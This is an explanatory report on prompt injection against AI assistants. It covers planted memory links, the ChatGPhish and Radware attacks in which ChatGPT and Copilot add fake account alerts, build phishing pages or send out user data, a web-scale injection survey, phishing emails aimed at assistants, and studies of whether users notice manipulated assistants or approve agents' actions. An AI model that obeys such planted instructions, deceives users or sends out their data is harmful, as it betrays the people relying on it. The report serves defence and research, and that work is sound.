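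Companies can search for these links. Microsoft published sample searches for its Defender security software that find links to AI assistants with words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite" in the prompt. The searches would also flag an innocent link that asks an assistant to cite its sources. They miss two of the five kinds of link in Yesilyurt's first post because they look for names like "grok" and "gemini" in the domain, while Yesilyurt's links to Grok and Google's AI Mode use x.com and google.com. Yesilyurt also suggested using link shorteners to count clicks. A shortened link hides the prompt from these searches and from users who follow Microsoft's advice to hover over a button before clicking.

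Microsoft also advises users not to paste prompts from untrusted sources, and to check any prompt for phrases such as "always" or "from now on" before using it. All the cases in its study used links, but a prompt copied from a list of productivity tips could carry the same request. Users can easily avoid the button by pasting the page's address into the assistant and asking for a summary themselves. This leaves out whatever the company added to the link, though the page itself can still contain instructions.

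Administrators have fewer options once a memory is in place. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, they can turn memory off for everyone, or search employees' memories and delete entries, but they can't restrict what kind of information Copilot stores. The audit log also doesn't record when a memory is saved, so a record of who clicked which link may be the best clue to where a strange preference came from.

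## Summaries that carry the attacker's message back to the user

When an assistant summarizes a page, document or email that contains a payload, it may include the attacker's message in its answer and so deceive the user. The attacker doesn't have to trick the user into supplying the material, because the user already wants help with it.

### ChatGPhish

*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on May 29, 2026, describes an attack that starts when someone reading a web page in Firefox uses the browser's menu to have ChatGPT summarize it. Firefox passes the page's content to ChatGPT. The researchers had added a few lines to the page instructing ChatGPT to put an account notice after any summary.

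ChatGPT followed the format. It wrote a normal summary of the software project on the page, then reported that someone had added a new device to the user's account and offered a link. The link went to a site the researchers had chosen, and nothing in the chat window showed that the link came from the page.

Two variations used an image instead of a text link. The first was a QR code, which the victim would scan with a phone. This would bypass the protections on the victim's computer, where people can hover over a link to see where it goes, company software may block known bad sites, and a password manager may detect that a sign-in page has the wrong domain.

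The second was a tracking image. When ChatGPT displayed the answer, a request for the image went to the researchers' server. According to Permiso, the server recorded the victim's IP address, browser type and the exact time. Earlier image attacks on ChatGPT put private text in the image's address, but this address was fixed, so the attacker learned only that somebody had read the page through ChatGPT. That could still help the attacker prepare a second attack on a particular person.

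A fixed address may also get past OpenAI's rule on which addresses ChatGPT loads, because an attacker can put the image on a public page where OpenAI's crawler can find it well before anyone asks for a summary. Permiso doesn't explain why its images loaded, so this is only a possible reason.

The researchers first tried this on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and got the same result on a page they hosted themselves, so it doesn't depend on GitHub. They don't consider it a Firefox bug, since the browser only passes the page along. They give no success rate and didn't test whether people would click.

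ChatGPT displayed the links and images without asking for approval. But the victim would lose a password only by clicking the link and typing the password into the attacker's site, so they had two more chances to stop.

Permiso reported the problem on April 29, and OpenAI's bug-reporting program replied the next day that it couldn't reproduce the behavior. Permiso sent a fuller report on May 1. The program first marked it "Not Applicable" and later called it a duplicate of an earlier report, evidently from someone else. The duplicate label doesn't show whether OpenAI considered the problem a flaw. Permiso's timeline ends with publication and mentions no fix, so it is safest to assume a summary can still contain such links.

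Assistants other than ChatGPT have this problem too. The Hacker News notes that Permiso showed in March how an attacker's email could shape Microsoft Copilot's summary of it. The same article describes WebPromptTrap, an attack on the open-source AI browser BrowserOS in which a summary of an ordinary-looking article persuaded users to approve an authorization step. BrowserOS fixed that flaw in version 0.32.0.

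### A shopping page written by the assistant

The security company Radware went further and had the assistant build the fraudulent page. Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* describes attacks on Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT. The payload was in an email the assistant read or in a shared document. Such a document can contain genuine company figures and look normal, because the attacker only needs permission to edit it or the account of someone who can.

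In the first version, the user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. The assistant followed the planted instructions and wrote a web page resembling an Amazon checkout, with fields for an email address, password, shipping address and credit card. It then told the user that the answer was ready and gave a link. Clicking the link downloaded the page as a file. When the user opened the file and filled in and submitted the form, the page sent the information they had entered to the researchers' server.

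The attacker chose the fields in advance but didn't need to know what the victim would ask for. According to Radware, a banking question would have produced a banking page. This version can therefore steal information the assistant has never seen, such as a card number that isn't in any chat or email.

In the second version, the user asked for help understanding a finance report, and the assistant collected facts it already had access to, including the user's name, home address, phone number, workplace, and the times they usually visited a café and came home. The assistant put these facts into a file and presented the file as its answer. The file sent the information out as soon as the user opened it, and the user didn't have to type anything. Radware calls this a one-click attack, but by its own description the user clicks once to download the file and then has to open it.

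Radware reported the behavior to Microsoft on January 16, 2026, and Microsoft passed the findings to its product team. Radware reported it to OpenAI on January 31, and OpenAI classified the report as "Not Applicable" four days later, much as it had responded to Schwartzman in 2024. Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's bug-reporting program, relayed OpenAI's view that Radware hadn't shown how this differed from persuading a victim to open any other malicious file.

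That objection partly holds for the shopping page, since a criminal could email a fake checkout page directly. It is weaker against the second version, because a file sent by a stranger wouldn't already contain the victim's address and daily routine. Only the assistant could add those, and it did so without the user's permission.

When Radware later repeated its tests, neither attack worked on either product. Those specific routes appear to be closed, though neither company is reported to have explained what it changed.

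### Who is deceived first

With pasted prompts and malicious links, the attacker has to deceive the user first, because the model receives nothing until the user acts. In Permiso's and Radware's attacks, the model followed the payload first, and the user then had to believe the model's output. The user still takes the last action in most of these attacks, but what the user gives away by taking it varies widely.

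| Attack | User's request | Last action needed | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permiso, tracking image | Summarize a page | None after the request | IP address, browser type, time |
| Permiso, link or QR code | Summarize a page | Type into the attacker's site | Whatever the user types |
| Radware, shopping page | Find cheap headphones | Submit the form | Password, address, card details |
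| Radware, finance report | Explain a report | Open the downloaded file | Facts the assistant could access |

A careful user has the best chance of avoiding attacks that require them to enter information. A form that requires a password and a credit card number for a price comparison is at least a little odd, and the user can see exactly what they are about to send. Someone who opens what they think is an explanation of a finance report has only one clue, which is that the assistant delivered the answer as a file to download.

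### Why people may believe the assistant

The account notice in Permiso's attack warns of a new device on the reader's ChatGPT account. It would look out of place at the bottom of a software project's page, which has nothing to do with the account, but it makes sense in ChatGPT's own window because OpenAI runs the account. The summary above the notice is also accurate, which gives the reader a reason to trust what follows.

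Radware offers three more reasons. The user started the conversation and is waiting for an answer, so the message isn't an interruption. The assistant can tailor the deception to the task and to what it knows about the user. And the warning signs companies teach employees, such as unknown senders, misspelled domains and unexpected sign-in requests, mostly concern messages from outside. Interviewed by Arntz (2026) for *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, the developer Apollo Raines makes the last point too, saying that people "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant."

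Neither Radware nor Raines supports these arguments with measurements. Radware's researchers showed that the software would produce the message, but they didn't compare how many people obey it with how many obey the same words in an email. Settling the matter would take an experiment that randomly shows people the same text either as an assistant's answer or as part of a web page, then counts how many in each group act on it. Researchers have separately tested the related question of whether people notice that someone has manipulated an assistant.

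What criminals choose to do provides some indirect evidence. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing malware*, reports that attackers built a custom assistant called "Plus 5.6" on the real ChatGPT website. It sent visitors to a fake security check, which tricked them into running a Windows command. That command could install software with access to their files, screen, webcam and microphone.

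This wasn't prompt injection, because the criminals had set up the assistant themselves. But they could have put the same link on any website, and they made the effort to put it on ChatGPT's. They evidently expected people to trust it more there. They could have been wrong about that, and the choice may also have helped them get past security software that blocks unfamiliar domains.

### What is on the open web

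ChatGPhish would matter much less if hardly any web pages contained instructions for AI models. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured how many do. Their search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive.

They began with phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and generated variants until they had 3,963. Searching the archive for these produced 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, such as those in articles explaining prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups and partly one by one. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

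This is about eight pages per million. Someone who had an assistant summarize 1,000 pages picked at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding one. The chance is probably lower still for most people, because they don't pick pages at random and the most popular sites had lower rates than obscure ones. These odds don't apply when an attacker sends a victim to a particular page.

Two search engines for internet-connected servers supplied further cases, bringing the total to 15,387. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them by the writer's apparent goal, and an injection could fall into several categories.

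| Apparent objective | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output junk | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of these injections don't target the person reading a summary. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers, which a user would notice at once. In the Common Crawl results, about 81% of the injections came from the site's operator, often as a defense against web-scraping companies. Under 2% came from visitors' comments and other posts.

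Phishing isn't one of the categories. The nearest thing to ChatGPhish is a template that makes the model send the user to a different website, which appeared 1,262 times, all on a single host. If criminals were using summaries for large-scale phishing in October 2025, they were doing it in ways this search couldn't find.

The search looked for known phrases in text, so it missed most injections in other languages, in images or in unusual wording. A site could also show its payload only to AI assistants and serve a harmless page to the archive's crawler. The figures are therefore a minimum. They are also more than a year old, and the paper cites a Google analysis that found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

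The researchers tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking each model to summarize the pages that contained them. They presented each page in four formats, for 5,200 trials in all. The models followed the injection 3.9% of the time when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, and 1.1% of the time when they left in its HTML code.

This is probably because most of the injections were hidden from human readers, and the HTML contains signs of this, such as a tiny font size. Plain text lacks those signs, so the payload looks like any other sentence. Part of the difference also comes from errors, which ended about a fifth of the HTML trials, mostly because the page was too long for the model. In six trials, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but obeyed it anyway.

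Those percentages probably understate the danger of a payload like Permiso's. In the study, 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task. Permiso's payload let ChatGPT do the task and only added something at the end, so the model had less of a conflict to detect.

### Phishing emails with two readers

Criminals have begun to target both a person and that person's AI assistant with the same email. On October 7, 2026, the security company Barracuda described a campaign whose emails contained a lure for the recipient and a hidden payload for the assistant. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, explains that the email looked like internal correspondence. Its "From" and "To" addresses were the same, and it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation.

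The email gave the human reader a password-protected attachment and its password. Security software often can't inspect such a file, and opening it would lead to malware or stolen credentials. If the reader ignored the email, the hidden text could still make their assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent. A reader who had rejected the message as suspicious might then go back to it because it was at the top of a summary.

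Another of Barracuda's real-world examples was an invoice email. Its hidden text instructed the assistant to list changing a supplier's payment details as a priority action in the summary. An employee who made the change would send the company's next payment to the attacker.

For the attacker, the second audience costs almost nothing. Let *d* be the chance that a recipient falls for the email directly, *f* the chance that an assistant reads it and follows the payload, and *a* the chance that a user who had ignored the email then acts on the summary. The total chance of success is

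*d* + (1 − *d*) · *f* · *a*

If *d* is 3%, *f* is 4% and *a* is 25%, the payload adds about one victim per hundred recipients to the three the attacker would get anyway. These numbers are invented, although 4% is close to the plain-text result on web pages. The payload can be worth including even if models almost never follow it. The main risk for the attacker is that a filter detects the hidden text and blocks an email that would otherwise get through.

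Barracuda didn't report how widespread the campaign was. Mascellino mentions no victims and no test of whether an assistant obeyed the hidden text, so the finding is evidence that criminals are trying this, but not that it works. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in July Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails that used added text to mislead AI-powered security filters. That text was meant to get the emails into inboxes, not to change what an assistant says about them.

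### Showing where the text came from

Permiso's main complaint is that ChatGPT displayed the attacker's links with no sign of their origin. The software could label such links fairly easily. A link is useful to the attacker only if its address is unchanged, so the software can compare every address in the answer with those on the page and mark the matches, for example as "link from the page you summarized". Sentences are harder to trace because the model rewrites them as it summarizes.

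Because a label only helps people who read it, the stricter option is to display no images from a summarized page and to show its links as plain text that the user can't click. Users would lose very little without the images, and removing them would have stopped both the QR code and the tracking image. Losing the links is more annoying, since people often want to visit a source the summary mentions. A reasonable compromise would be to keep links in the body of the summary, with the domain written beside each one, and remove any attached to an account warning or a sign-in request.

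Google adopted measures of this kind for its Gemini assistants, including removing suspicious web addresses and unsafe formatting from answers. *Invitation Is All You Need!*, whose 14 attack scenarios included phishing, reports that these protections were either ineffective or not yet in place during its tests. Google says it had deployed stronger ones to all users before the paper came out in 2025.

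None of this would remove the false alert. An attacker who can't use a link can have the assistant print a phone number or tell the user to search for a certain company. It also wouldn't cover Radware's files, which run in the user's browser, outside the chat window. Radware recommends controlling the HTML files an assistant generates and isolating anything in them that contacts an outside server. If the files couldn't contact any server, neither version of Radware's attack would have worked as demonstrated. Radware also recommends keeping the assistant from accessing information unrelated to the request, such as the user's home address when the request is to explain a finance report.

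Barracuda recommends stripping hidden elements and invisible characters from an email before the model sees it. This also suits web pages, where about 87% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to people. Raines supports the idea but calls it "an arms race", because attackers will find new ways to encode text. Such filtering also doesn't stop a visible payload, which an attacker can place far down a long document that the user wanted summarized to avoid reading it.

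Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to a supplier's details. The person approving needs to check the request with the supplier, using contact details the company already had. If they only read the assistant's summary, they are relying on the same text that deceived their colleague. An individual who receives an account warning can likewise ignore the link and open the account settings directly, where any new device would appear.

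## An experiment on whether people notice a manipulated assistant

A user who notices an assistant acting oddly may still be able to limit the damage. In *Are You Sure?* (February 2026), the largest experiment on this so far, Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to do with AI assistants that were already compromised, and most participants noticed nothing.

### Nine tasks and three warnings

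The experiment ran on HAT-Lab (short for Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform with working tools such as an email client. Participants thought they were there to complete tasks, and each did three of the nine in about 40 minutes. The assistant used GPT-4o, which had carried out the planned manipulations in 98.9% of trial runs, so almost everyone received a manipulated result. This is what went wrong in each task:

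- **Cover letters:** Hidden text in a job ad made the assistant write "Universität" instead of "University".
- **Hiring:** An invisible layer in one candidate's CV exaggerated that person's qualifications.
- **Medical report:** Hidden text in a depression questionnaire gave a patient a falsely high risk score.
- **Code review:** A comment in a job candidate's code misled the assistant about its quality.
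- **Web search:** The top search result made the assistant turn off its search tool and invent citations.
- **Programming advice:** A doctored developer guide led the assistant to recommend a malicious software package.
- **Email:** A message made the assistant collect personal data from other emails, send it to the attacker and delete the evidence.
- **Travel:** The description of a ride-hailing tool contained an instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fare.
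- **Appointments:** The assistant copied details of the user's heart surgery from a medical appointment into a flight booking.

The flight booking was a privacy failure with no attacker's instruction behind it. The other eight tasks all involved planted text.

Each participant also got one of three warnings. One group saw a notice at the start, much like a cookie banner. Another saw a small icon and a reminder with every answer. When the assistant produced something suspicious, the third group had to acknowledge a dialog box before continuing.

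Participants then answered a questionnaire about whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the assistant's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. To count as identifying the attack, a participant also had to correctly describe how it worked.

### What people noticed

People noticed something in 8.6% of cases with the one-time notice, 20.0% with the constant reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. The share who correctly identified the attack rose from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert. Of the 303 participants, 218 missed all three attacks.

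The participants were fairly experienced users. About 89% had a university degree, 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs, and half used AI every day.

The one-time notice did badly partly because only 24% of the people shown it noticed it. Participants' comments suggest other reasons. An IT professional had been "more focused on solving problems" than on risk alerts. A student had checked the first few results and trusted the rest because those were right, which is a sensible check for random errors but a poor one against an attacker who changes a single item.

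### How much the ease of checking mattered

The alert helped far more with some tasks than with others.

| Task | Noticed with one-time notice | Noticed with interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Travel | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. People can spot a strange spelling in a letter just by reading it, and checking a search result is fairly quick, but going through travel options or working out whether an email is genuine takes longer. The same people did the web search and email tasks, so the difference between those two can't be explained by one group being more careful.

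The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how much effort each check took. The email task also left less to find, because the assistant had deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) shows on four models that an attacker can keep any trace of an injection out of the assistant's final response. Even a careful reader will find nothing wrong with such a response. Hiding the injection this way depends on whether the assistant goes back to the user's task afterward.

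An alert can make people check for a problem, but it doesn't give them evidence they lack. Half of the people who saw the alert noticed a problem with the search results, so those who checked must have been fairly good at finding it. The 15% rate for email could mean that few people checked, or that many checked and found nothing.

Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt people and make checking easy. In the email task, for instance, the alert could have shown the message the assistant had just sent, so that participants would only have needed to recognize that they hadn't asked for it.

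### Experts, confidence and trust

Technical experts noticed attacks slightly less often than other participants with all three warnings. With the one-time notice, for example, experts noticed 6.8% of attacks, while other participants noticed 9.6%. The paper calls this the "Expert's Paradox" and argues that experts focus on the quality of the assistant's work and assume the process behind it is sound.

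The evidence for a paradox, in which experts notice fewer attacks than other people, is weak. Across all three groups, the published rates imply that experts noticed 44 of 357 attacks (12.3%) and everyone else noticed 84 of 552 (15.2%). Even if every answer were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. On the programming advice task, no experts noticed the attack, compared with 8.1% of the others, but that appears to be a difference of about three people.

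The result for education is stronger. Participants with a master's degree or PhD noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education. However, education was one of ten factors the researchers tested, and they didn't establish a cause. It is safer to conclude that expertise offered no visible protection than that it made people less likely to notice attacks.

Self-rated confidence didn't predict who noticed the attacks either. Before the tasks, about 75% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI. The more confident participants noticed 8.0% of attacks, and the less confident noticed 8.9%. People who said they often double-checked AI output did no better than people who said they didn't.

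Two answers did correlate with noticing an attack. People who had little trust in the assistant's result noticed an attack 23% of the time, compared with 7% for those who trusted it more. The figures were similar for people who found the result inconsistent with their expectations. The paper treats both as causes of noticing, but participants answered these questions after the task, in the same questionnaire. Someone who had spotted a false citation would naturally report less trust, so noticing may have influenced the answers instead.

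Warnings could increase trust among the people they failed to protect. Among participants who missed the attacks, those who had seen the reminder or the alert more often reported greater trust in AI. They took the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them, and one said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

In the alert group, people who missed the attacks also enjoyed the session more, rating it 4.59 out of 5, while those who noticed rated it 3.96. A company that judged such an alert by user satisfaction would therefore get its highest scores from the users for whom the alert hadn't worked. Participants also asked for real-time warnings more often than any other protection, with 61% choosing them.

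### Problems with the figures

The paper describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its tables list 183, 60 and 60. The results fit the tables. Sixty people doing three tasks each give 180 answers, and 45 of 180 is exactly 25.0%. Ninety-nine people would give 297 answers, and no whole number out of 297 rounds to 25.0%. Random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce groups this uneven, so the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

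With the smaller groups, only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so the 50% for web search is about ten people and the 15% for email is about three. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73% for web search and from 3% to 38% for email. The alert's overall advantage over the constant reminder, 25% against 20%, could also easily be due to chance. The gap between the one-time notice and the other two warnings is probably too large to be due to chance.

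Every task contained a manipulation, so the experiment can't show how often people would have found something "unusual" in an answer that hadn't been manipulated. This matters most for the alert, because someone who has just seen a warning about suspicious output may answer "unsure" without having found anything. The identification rates are more reliable because they count only people who correctly described the manipulation.

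The questionnaire may also have alerted participants to the manipulation. In the published example, the questions about noticing come just before one that reveals the manipulation and asks how serious it is. If participants filled in one questionnaire for each task, they knew about the first attack before they answered questions about the second. That would probably have raised the reported rates of noticing, so the true rates would be even lower.

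The order of the questions weakens another of the paper's conclusions, that people know when a task is risky but act no more safely. Participants rated the medical attack the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But they gave that rating after the attack had been described to them, so it doesn't show whether they thought the task was risky while doing it.

Noticing an attack also doesn't mean stopping it. By the time participants reported what they had noticed, the email assistant had already sent the data. They only had to acknowledge the alert. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people instead had to allow or deny each named action, and they blocked about 60% of those that went beyond the assigned task.

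### Experiments that recorded what people did

Two smaller studies avoid the problem of self-reporting. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people, most of them graduate students with security training, to write two short programs with ChatGPT's help. For eight participants, the researchers had changed the Custom Instructions, saved text added to every prompt, so that ChatGPT wrote insecure code. For the other 13, a malicious browser extension replaced the code as they copied it. Seventeen of the 21 submitted both programs with the planted flaws.

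The extension reversed Samoilenko's clipboard trick. People copied harmless code from ChatGPT but pasted something else into their answer. One participant saw that the pasted text was wrong, assumed it was left over from the previous participant, and submitted clean code. HAT-Lab's identification rate doesn't measure how often this happens, when people escape an attack without recognizing it.

As in HAT-Lab, neither confidence nor programming expertise had a clear effect. People who had considered that ChatGPT's output might be malicious tended to miss fewer flaws (a correlation of −0.44). Most participants knew that ChatGPT makes errors, but that awareness had almost no connection with how many flaws they missed. This suggests that expecting an attacker may matter more than expecting mistakes, though the evidence is weak because the study had only 21 participants and tested several correlations.

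In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) had 15 people set up a Windows computer with the help of a security chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice for three tasks and then, without telling them, bad advice for two. The computer's logs showed that eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it.

People were most skeptical of advice, such as disabling the screen lock, that conflicted with what they already knew. They mostly accepted a recommendation to run several antivirus programs at once, which sounds safer. Knowledge helped here because people could see the bad advice. In several HAT-Lab tasks, the manipulation happened where users couldn't see it, so knowing the subject was less useful.

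Lit and colleagues told participants to complete the tasks based on the chatbot's advice, and participants couldn't look anything up online, which probably made them more obedient than they would be at home. In both studies, the attacker also had much deeper access than a pasted prompt gives, through a stolen account, a browser extension or the model's own training. Still, most people went along with the manipulated assistant when researchers recorded their actions, so HAT-Lab's low rates aren't simply a product of its questionnaire.

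People sometimes notice that something is odd without considering an attack. None of the 15 participants in Kao and colleagues' study flagged the malicious instructions in README files, and in 40% of the 45 reviews, the reader marked only awkward grammar or phrasing. Similarly, in HAT-Lab's one-time notice condition, about two-thirds of those who noticed something couldn't correctly say what had happened. Attackers can make discovery even less likely by having a model polish the text.

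### What happens when warnings repeat

HAT-Lab can't show how well the alert would work after a month of ordinary use. Most alerts would then be false, but participants had little opportunity to learn this because they did only three tasks, in one sitting, and all three contained a manipulation.

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains an attack, and that a detector catches every attack but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would raise 100 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so a user who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right about 99% of the time. Any attack this rare causes the same problem unless the detector is extremely accurate.

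This is how warning fatigue develops, and people who work with AI agents already describe it. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when in a hurry. Some users switch the prompts off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, when the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

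Fatigue can also develop without any warnings, because users have less and less reason to check an assistant that works well. A teacher in the HAT-Lab study who had just used a manipulated assistant said they used to think people had to double- or triple-check AI, "but this was just fine."

Li and colleagues suggest training people with simulated attacks. In the reminder and alert groups, more than 90% of those who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future, but nobody checked whether they were. People who notice attacks may also be more cautious to begin with, and the training would have to work on people who miss them.

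### How often people would supply the text

None of these experiments measured how often a lure gets someone to paste a prompt or open a link. In HAT-Lab, the malicious files and messages were part of the assigned work. Someone who has pasted a stranger's prompt may remember doing it when the assistant starts to behave strangely, which is a clue HAT-Lab's participants lacked. But people willing to paste it may also be less suspicious than average, so the 8.6% could be too high or too low for them.

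No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often people paste a prompt into an assistant because someone asked them to. The nearest figures are for ordinary behavior and come from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), a survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly. About 39% of those who used them at work, and 35% of those who used them in their free time, gave the chatbots content they hadn't created themselves.

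At work, 12% did this and had also connected the chatbot to another program, such as their email or calendar, compared with 8% in their free time. A payload could do the most damage to these users. Neither technical skill nor concern about security predicted who shared other people's content.

The survey took place in the summer of 2024, and both chatbots and their connections to other software have spread since. It didn't measure how often people gave chatbots somebody else's text, and nearly all of that text must have been harmless. But the practice was already normal for more than a third of regular users, so an attacker doesn't need to teach people a new habit.

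In the phishing study *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants said they would open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 evaluations of AI-written messages aimed at a particular person. The odds were more than twice as high for the most personalized messages as for the least. Participants faced no consequences for their answers, so the rate in a real inbox could be quite different. Pasting a prompt also takes more effort than clicking a link.

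Criminals' behavior suggests the paste rate is well above zero. MITRE's *User Execution* (2025) catalogs ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error message offers a command as the solution. Attackers presumably wouldn't keep using it if nobody pasted the command. The catalog gives no success rate, though, and a person who believes their computer is broken has a stronger motive to paste than someone who sees a clever prompt on social media.

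Researchers could measure the missing rate fairly easily. Many companies already send employees simulated phishing emails and count the clicks. Researchers could similarly share a "productivity prompt" that contains a harmless instruction, such as to end the answer with a particular word, and count how many people paste it, how many notice the extra word, and how many report it.

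## What approval requests show and how often they stop an attack

An assistant that has followed a payload may still need the user's approval before it can do harm. The approval request stops the attack only if it appears and the user rejects it. Pressing Enter on a Claude link approves a prompt before the model has read it. A later request can be more specific, because the assistant is about to take a particular action, such as sending a file to a certain address.

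### The warning before ChatGPT opens a link

OpenAI built Safe Url to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. OpenAI says this is rare because the model usually refuses the attacker's instructions. When it happens, the software either blocks the transfer, so the model has to find another way to do the task, or shows the user the information and asks them to confirm before sending it. The check covers Deep Research, as well as page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Small applications that ChatGPT builds for a user run in a sandbox that can detect unexpected connections and ask for consent.

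For links, the check relies on the crawler's record of public addresses. If an address isn't in that record, a warning appears. In the example OpenAI published, the message is titled "Check this link is safe". It warns that the link isn't verified and may share data from the conversation with another site, shows the address, and lets the user copy the link or open it.

This display is fairly good because it shows the user the URL itself, not the model's explanation for opening it. The URL can still be hard to judge. A street name in plain text would stand out, but a payload can have the model encode the data first so the user can't read it.

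Personal information in a link isn't always a bad sign either. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user who asks where to buy a car nearby. ChatGPT may offer a link to a car site's London page, which is useful and also reveals to the site that the user lives in London. OpenAI advises people to check which website a link goes to and make sure they trust it.

Some warnings appear for reasons unrelated to danger. If a website's owner asks OpenAI not to catalogue the site, ChatGPT requires confirmation for every link to it. People who often use such a site will get used to approving, and OpenAI decided against a short list of trusted sites to avoid creating that habit. OpenAI's posts give no figures for how often the warning appears or how many people open the link anyway.

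### How often the model asks

Safe Url is a separate check, but for many other actions the model has to decide when to ask for approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and act on them for the user, asked first in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considered this an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. On email and banking sites, the product also had a "watch mode", which paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the conversation.

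The table compares those results from July 2025 with figures that OpenAI published a year later. The tests may have changed in between, so small differences mean little.

| Type of action | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| High-stakes messages | 99.9% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Actions in general | 91.0% | 94% | 94% | 93% |

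OpenAI doesn't report separate rates for models that have already followed a payload, which could be much lower. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, an assistant accepted an invented permission as real, and a model that treats permission as already granted could skip the approval request.

How much a missed question matters depends on what users would have answered. If the model asks with probability *a* and users approve with probability *r*, a harmful action goes ahead with probability

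(1 − *a*) + *a* · *r*

If a model asks for approval before 93% of harmful actions and users approve 75% of the requests, about 77% of harmful actions go ahead. Asking every time would only reduce this to 75%. If users approved just 5% of the requests, about 12% of harmful actions would go ahead, mostly ones the model never asked about. Training a model to ask more reliably therefore helps most when users read the requests.

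OpenAI has also tested whether written rules about when to ask reduce unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases. It gave models tasks in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. The rules cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra leaked data at about the same rate with the rules (4.5%) as without them (4.3%). The results don't show whether users would have approved the models' actions.

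A confirmation step doesn't protect users if the agent can approve it itself. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) got browser agents to complete actions their users had not authorized, such as granting an outsider access to an account, in all 73 runs without a defense.

### The agent's description and the actual command

The agent writes many approval requests in its own words. If it has followed a payload, its description may be false, and the user then approves a harmful action that was described as harmless.

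Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compared eight kinds of approval request, along with a version that had none.

| Design | What the approver sees |
|---|---|
| Chat question | A question in the agent's own chat |
| Agent's description | A request on the user's phone, in the agent's words |
| Session approval | A request to approve a whole session on the phone |
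| One-time code | A code with no link to a particular action |
| Payment summary | The recipient and the amount only |
| Trusted card | Every detail of the command, plus the agent's explanation marked as untrusted |
| Trusted card, no explanation | Every detail of the command and nothing from the agent |
| Trusted card, no phone | Every detail, shown on the agent's own computer |

A separate program that the agent can't reach produces the trusted card directly from the command. After the user approves, the program runs exactly the command it displayed. European rules for online payments similarly require the approval code to be tied to a particular amount and recipient, and to stop working if either changes.

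In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent does so but adds the attacker as a hidden recipient, whom its description leaves out. The trusted card lists both recipients in its title. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email when shown the agent's description, and all refused it when shown the card.

The main test used AgentDojo, a public collection of tasks with prompt injections. The agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting actions for the attacker's. When the approval request showed the agent's description, the attack succeeded 54% of the time. When it showed the trusted card, the attack succeeded 3% of the time, always through actions that the system allowed without asking for approval.

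The approver in this test was a short program that compared the whole card with what the task called for. Kodathala and colleagues describe it as better than any person could be. They also wrote programs to imitate weaker approvers. One checked only the main fields and missed some differences, including 20% of changed names in email addresses. Another approved 30% of requests without checking them. A third accepted the agent's explanation whenever one was on the screen. For this approver, the trusted card made no difference, and the attack succeeded 54% of the time with either display. Removing the explanation lowered the rate to 5%.

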